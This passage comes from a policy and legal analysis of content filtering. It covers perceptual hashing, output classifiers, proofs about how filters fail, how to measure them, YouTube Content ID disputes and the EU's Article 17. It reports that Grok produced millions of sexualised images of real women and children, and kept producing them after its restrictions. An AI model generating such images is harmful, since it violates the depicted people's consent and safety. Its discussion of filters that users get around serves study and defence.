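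PDQ, an algorithm Facebook published in 2019, follows the same principle but produces 256 bits. It first averages small areas of the picture. It then uses a mathematical transform to describe the result as a mixture of wave patterns of light and dark, which gives a 16 × 16 table of numbers. Each bit is 1 if its number is above the table's median and 0 otherwise. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) tested PDQ on files from Australian police investigations in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*.

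The site hashes the photographer's file once and keeps the hash as the reference. When a user uploads a compressed copy, the site hashes the upload and counts the bits that differ between the two hashes. This count is the distance, so if 2 of the 256 bits differ, the distance is 2. The hashes of unrelated pictures differ in about half their bits, which gives a distance of around 128. PDQ's developers recommend treating a distance of 30 or less as a match, so at a distance of 2 the site has found a copy.

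The pkg.go.dev documentation for a PDQ library gives the limit as 31. This makes almost no difference, because distances between the hashes of good-quality pictures are nearly always even numbers. The documentation also recommends discarding hashes with a low quality score, which PDQ gives to pictures that are too uniform to identify reliably.

A limit of 30 is less cautious than it looks, because real photographs are less random than coin tosses. If every bit were an independent coin toss, two unrelated pictures would come that close less than once in a trillion trillion trillion comparisons. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) reports about 50 million comparisons between different photographs, in which the closest pair was only 10 bits apart. That pair may have been shots of the same scene, since McKeown and Buchanan had removed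 only exact duplicates from the collection.

Hosts can share hashes without sharing the pictures, which is particularly useful for images of abuse. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) cited sharing hashes with smaller developers and non-profits as a reason for publishing the matching algorithm.

### What compression and cropping do to the hash

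McKeown and Buchanan also altered 250,000 photographs and compared each new version with its original. The table converts their average PDQ distances into bits.

| Change to the photograph | Average distance from the original |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression to 30% quality | 2 |
| Enlargement to 150% | 6 |
| Reduction to a 96-pixel thumbnail | 18 |
| Small watermark in one corner | 26 |
| Cropping 5% from each side | 83 |
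| A different photograph altogether | 128 |

With a limit of 30, the site would normally match the harbour picture after compression but not after cropping. Compression mainly removes fine detail, which hardly affects the broad patterns of light and dark. Cropping changes those patterns because it shifts everything that remains relative to the edges, although a person would still recognise the harbour. The watermark is a borderline case because individual pictures vary widely around the average. Dalins and colleagues used a larger logo, and a limit of 30 would have missed just over half of their watermarked pictures.

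The site could raise its limit to 83 bits to catch the average cropped copy, but it would then match many unrelated pictures. If distances followed a bell curve with the spread that McKeown and Buchanan measured, an unrelated picture would fall within 83 bits about once in 45 million comparisons. A site with 10 million reference hashes makes 10 million comparisons for every upload, so roughly one innocent upload in five would match something.

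PDQ would also fail to recognise the same harbour photographed from the opposite quay, because perceptual hashing compares whole pictures rather than the things in them. Ofcom gives the example that two very different pictures of the same hamburger should not match, whereas two very similar pictures of different hamburgers may. This is a minor limitation for a host looking for copies.

### Block, pay or allow

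After a match, the host has to decide whether to block the upload. If it has a licence, it can publish the picture and pay the photographer. It can also allow the upload if the photographer posted it herself or gave the user permission.

Payment cannot resolve the sharing of intimate images without consent. Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) recommends that certain services look for these images with a hash database at least as good as that of StopNCII.org, the leading such collection. According to Global Dating Insights' *Ofcom Strengthens Rules on Non-Consensual Intimate Images*, Ofcom has since formally issued the new rules.

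Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) distinguishes between verified hashes and unverified ones, which come from pictures that nobody had confirmed as abusive when the hashes entered the database. A host should review the first upload that matches an unverified hash. It may then remove later matches without reviewing each one if it is confident enough in the technology, though human moderators should still check an appropriate share. These checks limit the damage from a mistaken entry, which could otherwise block a lawful picture on every service that uses the database.

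Under the same rules, hosts should balance precision (the share of matches that are correct) against recall (the share of prohibited pictures that the software finds). They should record how they struck this balance and review it at least every six months. This seems a practical way to apply a proportionality standard, because a host has to justify its threshold instead of leaving the default.

### Output controls in the order they act

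An AI provider can intervene at more points than a host, starting with the training data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes filters that reduce the amount of personal information in the data and classifiers that help keep out harmful or sensitive material. Upload matching also works well here because training files, like uploads, exist before the check, so a provider can compare them with hashes of known abuse images. The provider can also use slow, thorough methods because no user is waiting for a response.

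A model cannot memorise a song's lyrics if the provider removes every copy from the training data, including those on fan sites and in forums. Removing prohibited pictures is less reliable because the model can still produce such pictures by combining elements it learned from separate, lawful ones. Lee and colleagues note that compiling a training dataset takes extensive automation as well as human decisions, so some sorting errors will remain.

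The provider can then train the model to refuse certain requests. When OpenAI (2025) added image generation to GPT-4o, it described the chat model's refusals as a first line of defence, because the chat model could decline to start the image generator.

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) argues that alignment training mostly changes the probabilities of a model's outputs and leaves its abilities in place. If P(y) is the original probability of an output y, and training multiplies it by a weight w(y), the new probability is P(y)w(y) divided by the sum of these products over all outputs. Training can therefore make an output less likely, but an output that was possible before remains possible unless its weight is exactly zero.

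The argument does not show how large the remaining probability is. Training might reduce the rate of prohibited answers from one in a hundred relevant requests to one in a million. A service that received ten million such requests would still produce about ten prohibited answers, while a small service might never produce any.

A provider can check a prompt before it uses computing power to generate an answer. OpenAI has trained the safety model in ChatGPT Images 2.5 to reason about what a prompt is meant to achieve. A provider can also compare any pictures the user attaches with hashes of known abuse material, as a host can with uploads. But a provider can't reliably predict the output from the prompt. A harmless request can produce a prohibited picture, and a request that mentions nudity may be for a medical illustration.

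The provider's last opportunity to check an output comes after it is generated and before the user sees it. A finished picture can go through a single check, while a video needs several. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, for a video generator released in 2025, lists checks on individual frames, audio transcripts and written scene descriptions. For text, Microsoft runs both the prompt and the answer through a set of classifiers.

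### Searching an index of protected text

Classifiers are a poor way to find copyrighted song lyrics, because nothing in a line of verse shows that somebody owns it. A provider can instead search the output for known lyrics. Microsoft offers companies that build on language models a tool that flags known lyrics, articles, recipes and some web content, and a companion tool that looks for code from public GitHub repositories.

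Comparing every answer with millions of texts one by one would take too long, so a provider can use an index. In a simple version, the provider cuts each protected text into overlapping runs of, say, five words and records which texts contain each run. It then cuts the chatbot's answer into runs of the same length and looks them up in the index.

A twelve-word line contains eight five-word runs, from words 1 to 5, words 2 to 6 and so on to words 8 to 12. If all eight occur one after another in the same song, the answer contains the whole line. A single run proves little, since thousands of texts may share a phrase such as "at the end of the". In 2024 Microsoft treated more than 11 words of a song as protected, a limit the twelve-word line just exceeds. The limit for a filter can be lower than the one researchers use for memorisation, because a filter has to stop copying whatever its cause.

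If the model gets the sixth word wrong, five of the eight runs no longer match, and the longest unbroken match is only six words. The provider can allow for small differences, but it will then flag more text that merely resembles a song. The host makes a similar choice when it decides how many differing bits to accept.

An index search also misses anything not in the index. Microsoft warns that its code index is current only to 6 April 2023, so the search will not find code added to GitHub later. Keeping the index up to date is therefore part of preventing copies, and rightholders can help by supplying new works, as they do for hosts.

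After finding a match, an AI service can block the answer or revise it, as Microsoft suggests. For example, a chatbot might summarise a song instead of quoting it. Revising an answer is less drastic than refusing to give one, but a host seldom has that option because somebody else made the file.

### Scoring a category

An index of known pictures cannot be used to identify one that nobody has seen before. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* reproduces a diagram that orders image comparison methods from exact comparison of bits, through hashes such as PDQ, to machine learning that deals with a picture's meaning. Methods closer to the machine learning end find more of the relevant pictures but need more computing power.

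Classifiers use this kind of machine learning. A developer collects labelled examples, such as sexual and non-sexual pictures, and trains the classifier until it usually scores one group high and the other low. The classifier can then score pictures it was not trained on. The score can be a number or a grade. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each with the grades safe, low, medium and high. The default setting blocks content graded medium or high, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering with Azure AI Studio*, but customers can change it.

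Some invented scores show what a threshold can achieve. Suppose a classifier for sexual imagery gives these results:

- an explicit picture: 0.95
- a medical illustration: 0.70
- a badly lit explicit picture: 0.60
- a beach photograph: 0.20

With a threshold of 0.80, the provider blocks the first picture but lets the badly lit one through. With a threshold of 0.50, it blocks both explicit pictures but also the medical illustration. No threshold would sort all four correctly, because the illustration scores higher than the badly lit explicit picture. The provider would need a better classifier, or a second one that recognises medical illustrations.

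A high score is also harder to verify than a hash match. A moderator with access to the original can check a match by comparing the two pictures. With a high score, there may be no original, so the moderator has to judge the picture against a definition.

### Copies, variants and time

Copies of an uploaded photograph vary little in practice, because most people who share one want it to look like the original. But two generated pictures of the same person may have hashes as far apart as those of unrelated photographs, so the hash of a reported deepfake is little help in detecting the next one.

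The hash can still stop that particular deepfake from spreading. Under the British rules, a host that learns of an abusive intimate image missing from its database should take reasonable steps to have the hash added. An AI provider could do the same when it discovers its system has produced such an image. Hosts could then recognise the image before many people had seen it.

Time is rarely a problem for upload matching. *Crate yume_pdq*, the documentation for a PDQ tool on docs.rs, reports that hashing a picture and searching 10 million hashes takes about 20 milliseconds of processor time on suitable hardware. A host can also hold back an upload for a while without annoying anyone except the uploader. Ofcom allows hosts to check pictures either before other users can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards.

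People who use an image generator already wait for the picture, so one more check adds little delay. Text is harder because chatbots usually display an answer word by word while the model is still generating the rest. The first five words of a song do not show whether the chatbot will recite the whole chorus. The provider can hold back each passage until the filter has checked it, which makes the answer appear in bursts, or it can display the words immediately and check them as they appear.

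For that second method, Microsoft guarantees a warning only within about 1,000 characters of the prohibited passage, or roughly 170 English words, which is longer than a verse of many songs. Microsoft also warns that text it flags afterwards as protected may not qualify for its Customer Copyright Commitment, under which it defends customers against certain copyright claims. A provider with a duty to prevent copied lyrics should therefore hold text back, though perhaps only when an answer begins to match a protected work, so that most answers still appear as quickly as before.

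### Purpose, audience and later review

A host can see how an uploaded song is used, for example in a video that reviews the album. A generative AI provider can see the prompt, which sometimes reveals more than the output does. A nude picture might show a consenting model, whereas a request to undress "my colleague in this photo" suggests that the user has not asked her. But users who request lyrics seldom say whether they want to quote them in a review, and they may not have decided. Neither upload matching nor output filtering can reliably identify when a legal exception applies.

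Once a copied photograph is uploaded publicly, the photographer can find it and other users can report it. A generated picture at first reaches only the person who asked for it, who has little reason to complain. The host can therefore learn a good deal about its filter's failures from notices, but the AI provider has to look for failures itself by testing the system. A missed output reaches fewer people at first than a missed upload, which can reach millions, but other users may be able to exploit the same weakness in the generator until the provider finds and corrects it.

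The host also keeps the file, so it can search its archive again when new hashes arrive. Ofcom's measure covers pictures already on a service when the host introduced matching. If moderators decide a block was a mistake, they can publish the same file. A provider can at most keep records of its outputs and use them to improve its filter, within the limits of privacy law. If the model runs on the user's own computer, the provider may not have those records.

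Human review is also less useful for generated outputs. A host can send a doubtful upload to a moderator and publish it the next day. Few chatbot users would wait that long, so the software's decision is usually final. The provider has to set its threshold for blocking outputs accordingly.

### Where upload matching carries over

Matching remains the better tool whenever the prohibited output is a copy. An index search works well for verbatim lyrics and news articles. A perceptual hash can identify a near-copy of a known picture, whether the model memorised it in training or the user attached it and asked for a small change. A provider can also check its training data, users' attachments and generated pictures against lists of known abuse images.

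The British rules already apply hash matching to some generated images. They cover services where users generate or upload images, provided the service makes those images public. A social network with a built-in image generator may therefore have to compare the generator's public images with known hashes. This will catch copies but hardly any new deepfakes, for which the network needs classifiers or restrictions on what the generator can do.

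### Theoretical limits of separate filters

Some researchers have tried to establish limits on filters that no engineering could remove. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that have no access to the model's internal workings. Its main result concerns prompt filters and assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic problems that someone can set quickly but nobody can solve without a certain amount of computing time.

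They also assume that the filter runs much faster than the model. This is realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and might need supervision itself. On these assumptions, they prove that models can exist for which no prompt filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. They accept that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, so the proof does not show whether or how often current prompt filters fail. It is still a good reason not to rely on a small, fast prompt filter alone.

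Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, even those with more computing power than the model. The result applies when the harm is hard to recognise from the output, as in their example of a complex business plan that saves money by subtly recommending the exclusion of clients with certain characteristics. If it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful, they write, an output filter is trivial to construct. Copied lyrics and explicit pictures are much closer to this easy case, so Ball and colleagues' general conclusion that filters outside the model cannot make AI safe is a weak objection to a duty to filter them.

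Dutt and colleagues tested filters on a range of models that already had safety training. In one arrangement, the filter chose the answer with the lowest risk score from several candidates. Harmful answers became rarer as the researchers allowed the filter more attempts, but the rate levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. The remaining rate may partly reflect the measurement, because the researchers identified harmful answers by keywords. This method can count a warning about a dangerous act as harmful and miss harm expressed in other words. The test used text prompts about cybersecurity and other safety topics, so it offers little guidance on how well image filters work.

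Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, call a filter perfect if it blocks every prohibited output and passes every permitted one. Under their assumption that the model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if an algorithm can decide, for every possible text, whether the rule prohibits it.

The proof has two parts. If such an algorithm exists, the filter can run it. Conversely, if a perfect filter exists, the algorithm can take a text, search for a prompt that produces it and see whether the filter blocks it.

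Software can enforce a ban on a list of phrases by searching for them, but no algorithm can correctly predict, for every possible computer program, whether it would perform a harmful action. If a rule bans programs that would perform such an action, a filter that stops every prohibited output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

The theorem matters much less for real services. Amer and colleagues point out that if outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter always exists in principle, although there may be no general method for finding it. The same is true of pictures of a fixed size, since there are only finitely many. The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error rate, so an imperfect filter could still almost never fail in ordinary use.

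A filter that receives only the output cannot distinguish lawful from unlawful uses of lyrics or intimate images of adults, however sophisticated it is, unless the provider also gives it a list of licensed songs or a record of consent.

Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule against outputs with a certain meaning or effect should state a tolerated error rate and the kinds of use and adversary it applies to. The adversary matters because the average error rate can be low even when deliberate misuse succeeds. If a share α of requests comes from people trying to get past the filter, and a share σ of those attempts succeeds, at least ασ of all requests produce a prohibited output. For example, if one request in a thousand is such an attempt and 2% of attempts succeed, there are 20 prohibited outputs per million requests, even if the filter never fails for anyone else.

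## How much prevention counts as effective

Twenty prohibited outputs per million requests can be a good or bad result, depending on what the law means by "effective". The Council's 2018 draft and Article 17 both use the word without setting a figure. The EU ban on AI systems that generate certain sexual material requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" it, but doesn't set a figure either.

### Installed, rarer or almost never

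In the weakest sense, a company's prevention is effective if it has installed a suitable measure, such as matching uploads against a well-kept set of reference files. A stricter standard requires the prohibited item to become rarer, and the strictest requires that it almost never appear. Users may work around a good filter, so installing one doesn't guarantee that the item becomes rarer. Even if the item does become much rarer, the company may still deliver a great deal of it because so many people ask for it.

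Article 17 mostly uses the weakest sense of "effective". It judges a host by the means it used, so a host with the best affordable filter has done enough even if the filter misses a lot of infringing content. Poor results matter mainly as evidence that a better filter was available.

The AI ban requires more. The article's phrase "reliably prevent" suggests that the prohibited output should almost never occur, while recital 12 of the European Union's 2026 regulation accepts a sufficient reduction, which is closer to requiring that the output become rarer. The most plausible reading is that a provider must reduce the rate to a level that is tolerable for the material concerned, which is very close to zero for child sexual abuse material. The recital also calls for the reduction "in each specific case", which suggests that a good average of the kind the Chinese thresholds measure would not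 be enough.

A reduction also has to be measured from a starting point, and the regulation does not specify one. Suppose one developer trained an image model on pornography, so that 10% of abusive test requests succeeded until safeguards cut the rate to 0.1%. Another developer removed explicit pictures from the training data, so its rate started at 0.2% and also fell to 0.1%. The first developer achieved a 99% reduction and the second only 50%, but the two systems are equally dangerous to the person in the photograph. An authority should therefore judge a system by its remaining rate rather than by the reduction.

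The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. This figure is a rough baseline for society as a whole. Researchers could repeat the survey in a few years to see whether such abuse had become rarer, but they would miss victims who never found out, and they could not tell which provider deserved credit or blame.

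### Rare outputs and frequent mistakes

When prohibited content is rare, a filter can catch nearly all of it and still be wrong almost every time it blocks something.

A hypothetical service produces 10 million outputs a day, of which 100 (1 in 100,000) are prohibited and 9,999,900 are lawful. Its classifier catches 99% of the prohibited outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful ones. The second column replaces the classifier with a matcher that has the same catch rate but wrongly flags only 1 in 10 million lawful outputs.

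| Per day | Classifier | Matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited outputs blocked | 99 | 99 |
| Prohibited outputs missed | 1 | 1 |
| Lawful outputs blocked | about 10,000 | about 1 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | about 1% | about 99% |

A classifier blocks a share c of prohibited outputs and wrongly blocks a share f of lawful ones. If p is the share of all outputs that are prohibited, the share of blocks that are correct is pc / (pc + (1 − p)f). For half the blocks to be correct, f has to be about as small as p. In this example, the classifier could wrongly block only about 1 lawful output in 100,000, a hundredth of its actual rate.

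The matcher's large apparent advantage depends on the assumption that all 100 prohibited outputs are copies of items on its list. If only 10 are, the matcher blocks about 10 and lets 90 through. This is likely on a service whose users make new sexual images of real people. There, only the classifier blocks many prohibited outputs, and the provider has to address the classifier's mistakes.

One remedy is to run a slower second check on the outputs that the first check flags. Suppose the first check uses 1% of the computing power needed to produce an output, and the second uses 100%. Running the second check on every output would double the computing power needed. If it runs only on the flagged outputs, about 0.1% of the total, the two checks together add 1.1%. If the second check clears 99% of the wrongly flagged outputs and confirms 98% of the prohibited ones, the number of lawful outputs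 blocked falls from 10,000 to 100 a day, while the number of prohibited outputs missed rises from 1 to 3.

With figures like these, a provider would struggle to argue that a second check costs too much. Whether it should use one depends on the material, because letting through two more copied choruses a day seems acceptable if it prevents 9,900 wrongful blocks, but letting through two more images of child abuse does not.

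Other ways of using computing power are less effective. Letting a filter choose among eight candidate answers takes roughly eight times as much computing power as producing one, yet in the tests by Dutt and colleagues extra candidates eventually stopped helping. A proportionality rule should therefore be based on how much prevention additional spending would achieve, since high total spending does not necessarily mean that a provider has prevented much.

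### Claims and disputes on YouTube

YouTube's upload matching system, Content ID, made 2,502,941,368 copyright claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. The system accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site, although only 4,454 rightholders actively used it. In over 90% of cases, they took the advertising revenue instead of blocking the video.

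Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of these claims, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of the disputes. The other 99.49% were not necessarily correct just because nobody disputed them.

An uploader who earns nothing from a holiday video has little reason to object if a record company collects the revenue. Others may be afraid to object or may not know how. Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *We learn through mistakes*, interviewed creators about copyright moderation and found that most censored or adjusted their work before posting it. Fear of punishment and the inability to use appeal procedures influenced what they made. Dispute figures do not include these changes because they happen before anything is posted.

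Successful disputes give only a rough idea of the error rate. About 8.7 million disputes succeeded in 2025, equal to 0.35% of all claims. That would be the error rate if every successfully disputed claim was wrongful and uploaders disputed every wrongful claim. If uploaders disputed only one wrongful claim in ten, the rate would be about 3.5%, or 87 million claims a year. The rate could also be below 0.35%, because some of the claims that uploaders defeated may have been valid.

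That is possible because no neutral person decides these disputes. According to Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, a dispute goes to the claimant, who has 30 days to release or reinstate the claim. The uploader wins if the claimant releases it or does not reply. A record company may therefore let a good claim lapse because it is busy, or reinstate a bad one out of stubbornness.

According to the same page, uploaders lost about 1.4 million disputes over claims from the second half of 2023 and appealed only 6% of them. Yet they won 54% of all appeals, a figure that includes appeals made without a prior dispute. People who appeal probably have better cases than people who don't, so we can't assume that half of the abandoned disputes were also good, but many uploaders seem to have given up too early.

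Losing an appeal is also weak evidence that the claim was valid. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) describes a company that used an automated tool to claim a musician's recording of a 19th-century folk song. YouTube rejected both of her appeals, but the company dropped the claim within minutes of a reporter asking about it.

Comparing dispute rates can also mislead. In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13% of the claims that rightholders made by hand and 0.54% of the automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. The manual rate may be higher because people make more mistakes than the software, or because they handle harder cases that the software never flagged.

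### What the claim figures leave out

The number of claims a filter generates does not show how much it missed. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* reports on unauthorised uploads that together drew more than 250 million views. Over 200,000 people had watched Disney's new *Lilo & Stitch* film on the site around the time of its release. A YouTube spokesperson replied that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in the past year. Both figures can be true, because a filter can flag many videos and still miss a popular film. The digital rights group EFF had already objected when YouTube's first report, for early 2021, cited large payments to labels and studios as a sign that the system was working.

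A better method is to upload material whose legal status the tester already knows. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert did this in *Out of Tune?* with several thousand private videos. Such a test can find both works the filter missed and wrongful claims, without relying on complaints. The paper describes the technology behind Content ID as advanced and distinguishes it from the institutional arrangements around it.

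A correct match does not establish infringement. Google gives the example of a news channel that supplied public domain footage of a Mars rover as its own reference file. Content ID correctly recognised the footage on other channels, including NASA's, and made claims against them even though the news channel did not own it.

Wrongful blocks caused by invalid reference files come in clusters. A matcher that wrongly flags 1 output in 10 million on average could make no mistakes for months and then block thousands of lawful outputs because of a single bad file. An AI provider with an index of protected lyrics would have the same problem if a publisher registered a public-domain folk song. The provider should therefore report how many of its reference files turned out to be invalid, as well as how often the software matched correctly.

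### How often models copy

Figures on copied text are easy to misread because researchers and rightholders may want to know different things. The extraction of a *Harry Potter* novel from Llama 3.1 70B showed what a determined tester can obtain. It did not measure how often ordinary users receive protected text. A chatbot that copies almost nothing in daily use might still output most of a novel when a specialist tries to extract it. It is also possible that no specialist can extract a whole book from a chatbot, but that it outputs a song's chorus whenever a user names the song.

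If prevention counts as effective when it makes the prohibited outputs rarer, the relevant measure is how often they appear in ordinary use. The extraction results matter a lot if the standard is that the outputs almost never appear, because they show that the model can still produce the text. For a duty about song lyrics, the rate in ordinary use seems more important, since few people would go to great trouble to extract lyrics they can look up elsewhere.

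The ordinary rate also depends on which requests the provider counts. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is for song lyrics, and the chatbot recites protected lyrics in half of those cases. The provider can truthfully report that only 1 answer in 20,000 contains copied lyrics, even though the safeguard fails on half of the requests for lyrics. The failure rate on lyrics requests is more useful for judging the safeguard, while the rate across all answers is more useful for estimating how much copying takes place.

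Measuring copying requires a definition of a copy. Most tests look for resemblance. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) instead proposes asking whether the model could have produced the output without a particular work in its training data. Under this test, if C is the set of works and g(C) is everything a model trained on them can generate, an output infringes on the work c if it belongs to g(C) but not to g(C without c).

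A simple example shows how far this departs from resemblance. If three works are the points 0, 5 and 10 on a line, a model that can produce anything between the works it was trained on can produce every point from 0 to 10. Without the work at 0, it can produce only the points from 5 to 10, so everything below 5 depends on that work. Without the work at 10, it loses everything above 5. Without the work at 5, it loses nothing, because it can still reach 5 by combining the other two. An exact copy of the middle work would therefore be permissible, but an output at 3, which is identical to none of the works, would infringe.

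Liang and Lu acknowledge that their criterion and resemblance can diverge. The criterion may capture something artists care about, which is a model imitating them without copying a line. But it is unsuitable for testing whether a lyrics filter works. Nobody can retrain a large model without each song in turn, and a songwriter whose chorus appears word for word will still object even if the model could have produced it another way. A test of copied lyrics should count runs of matching words above a set length and report that length.

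### Grok in January 2026

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best-documented case of safeguards failing on a deployed image generator. Outsiders could count its pictures because it posted them publicly on X. X introduced a feature for altering real photographs on 29 December 2025, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, and users soon asked Grok to undress women and children.

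Conger, Freedman and Thompson report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) that Grok generated more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that studies online abuse, each estimated how many were sexualised. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gives a third figure, using a different definition.

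| Who estimated | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January, sorted by two AI models, with manual checks of a selection | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | People in sexual positions, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | About 65%, or 3 million |
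| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

The center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Even if the center classified every image correctly, sampling error means the true total could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. That range is wide, but a regulator could not accept any figure in it.

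These estimates do not count breaches of the EU ban, which did not yet apply. Many of the bikini pictures would fall outside it anyway, because recital 12 excludes partly nude pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the center also did not examine the prompts or the original photographs or determine whether anyone had consented. An authority applying the ban would have to sort the images again by the legal definition.

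If the provider had applied the classifier from the earlier example to these 4.4 million images, treating the 1.8 million sexualised ones as prohibited, it would have missed 18,000 prohibited images in nine days and wrongly blocked about 2,600 others. More than 99% of its blocks would have been correct, compared with 1% in the earlier example, because prohibited images made up a much larger share of the total. A provider whose service attracts abusers therefore cannot rely on a catch rate that would be adequate for other services, but it also has less reason to worry about wrongful blocks.

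X reacted in stages. On 8 January it limited Grok's image creation on the platform to paying users. The measure sharply reduced the number of images but left the function available to anyone willing to pay. A spokesperson for the British prime minister objected that it "simply turns" the ability to create unlawful images "into a premium service" (Fortune, 2026).

The following week, X said that it no longer let anyone ask Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the chatbot then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

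For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested the system after these changes. According to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round. In the second, it did so for 29 of 43 (67%), even when the reporters had said that the person did not consent. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts, so a much better result was possible at the time. That comparison is the most damaging part of the test under a rule that refers to the state of the art.

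Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions* notes that the fall from 82% to 67% may be due to chance. A simple calculation supports this, since with so few prompts the 95% range for the change runs from an improvement of about 32 percentage points to a deterioration of about 3.

Grok's public account, however, no longer produced images in such large numbers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. X could therefore have shown that it had taken measures and that the pictures had become rarer in public, but not that Grok reliably refused to make them. The restrictions also did not remove the images already posted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the center's sample were still accessible on 15 January.

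### Who should measure, and with what

The provider can best measure its own failures, because it has the outputs and can test the system as often as it likes, but it also has the strongest reason to choose a flattering test. Outside researchers lack that motive but depend on access. They could count Grok's pictures on X but not those made in its app. Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the group's research into such images. Musk also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

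An authority does not have to rely on voluntary cooperation. Under recital 33 of the EU regulation, the AI Office can request information and carry out on-site inspections. It would be sensible for providers to measure effectiveness continuously and for the authority to repeat some of the tests with its own material. Independent researchers could check both sets of results if the law gave them access.

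Reviewing a sample of real outputs will not be enough to establish a classifier's catch rate. In the illustrative service with 10 million outputs a day, suppose the provider reviews a random sample of 10,000 outputs that its classifier let through and finds nothing prohibited. When a random sample of n items contains no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. Here that allows for up to 3,000 missed outputs a day. Since the classifier blocks only 99 prohibited outputs a day, its catch rate could be as low as 3%.

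The provider needs a test set of requests that its system should refuse, including plain requests, attempts to get round the safeguards and kinds of misuse that people have already reported. It also needs a set of lawful requests that look similar, such as requests for medical illustrations and swimwear advertisements. Otherwise, a system that refuses everything would get a perfect score. The provider should report the results for each group separately, because a combined figure can hide failures among a large number of easy refusals.

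The number of test prompts limits how low a failure rate the provider can claim. A system that refuses all of 43 abusive prompts might still comply with up to 7% of similar ones. To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, the provider would need about 300,000 tests with no failures. Software can run that many, but people would have to check that it scores the results correctly. Such testing for child sexual abuse material is possible only where national law protects the testers.

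The authority should keep part of its test set secret and replace that part regularly. Otherwise a provider could train its filter on the known prompts and do well on them without becoming any safer. The authority can publish failure rates while withholding the prompts that produced harmful outputs, since people could reuse them.

Providers should run the full test before release and after every significant change to the model, the filter or the functions they offer users. After fixing a reported weakness, they should repeat the relevant part of the test with new variations of the request, since the fix may stop only the exact wording reported. Fixed intervals are useful as a minimum, but testing only every six months, the interval Ofcom allows between reviews of hash matching, would be too infrequent for an image generator. Grok's output rose fourteenfold within nine days of Musk's posts,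 and X changed its restrictions twice in the following week.

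## Lawful content that filters block

A filter can correctly identify a song in a video review of an album, but the host may still be wrong to block the review, because the reviewer may be entitled to quote the song. Under Article 17(7) of the copyright directive, cooperation between hosts and rightholders must not make lawful uploads unavailable. Every EU country must also let users rely on exceptions for uses such as quotation and parody, whereas countries could previously choose whether to adopt these exceptions.

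If the host blocks a lawful upload anyway, Article 17(9) of the European Union's directive lets the user complain. The host must deal with the complaint without undue delay and have a person review the decision. A rightholder who asks for a block must justify the request. If the user and the host still disagree, the user can turn to an impartial out-of-court body or go to court. The directive also requires hosts to mention the exceptions in their terms and conditions.

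### Poland's case against upload filters

In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), Poland asked the Court of Justice of the EU to annul the preventive duties in Article 17. It argued that hosts could avoid liability only by checking every upload in advance with automatic filters. Algorithms would then decide what was unlawful before anyone had seen it, and Poland also argued that the directive gave hosts "carte blanche" in designing them. Even if a host later restored a lawful video, the delay could make it worthless. For instance, a parody of an election debate will interest few people a fortnight after the debate.

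Despite the outcome, the Court agreed that Article 17 in practice requires hosts to check uploads in advance. It noted that nobody defending the article at the hearing could name an alternative to automatic tools. It also held the EU legislature responsible for the resulting restriction on free expression, even though private companies run the filters.

Poland lost because the Court found the safeguards sufficient. Poland had suggested that hosts should only have to seek licences and remove works after notice. The judges replied that this would restrict speech less but would also protect copyright less effectively. They then set conditions for a lawful filter:

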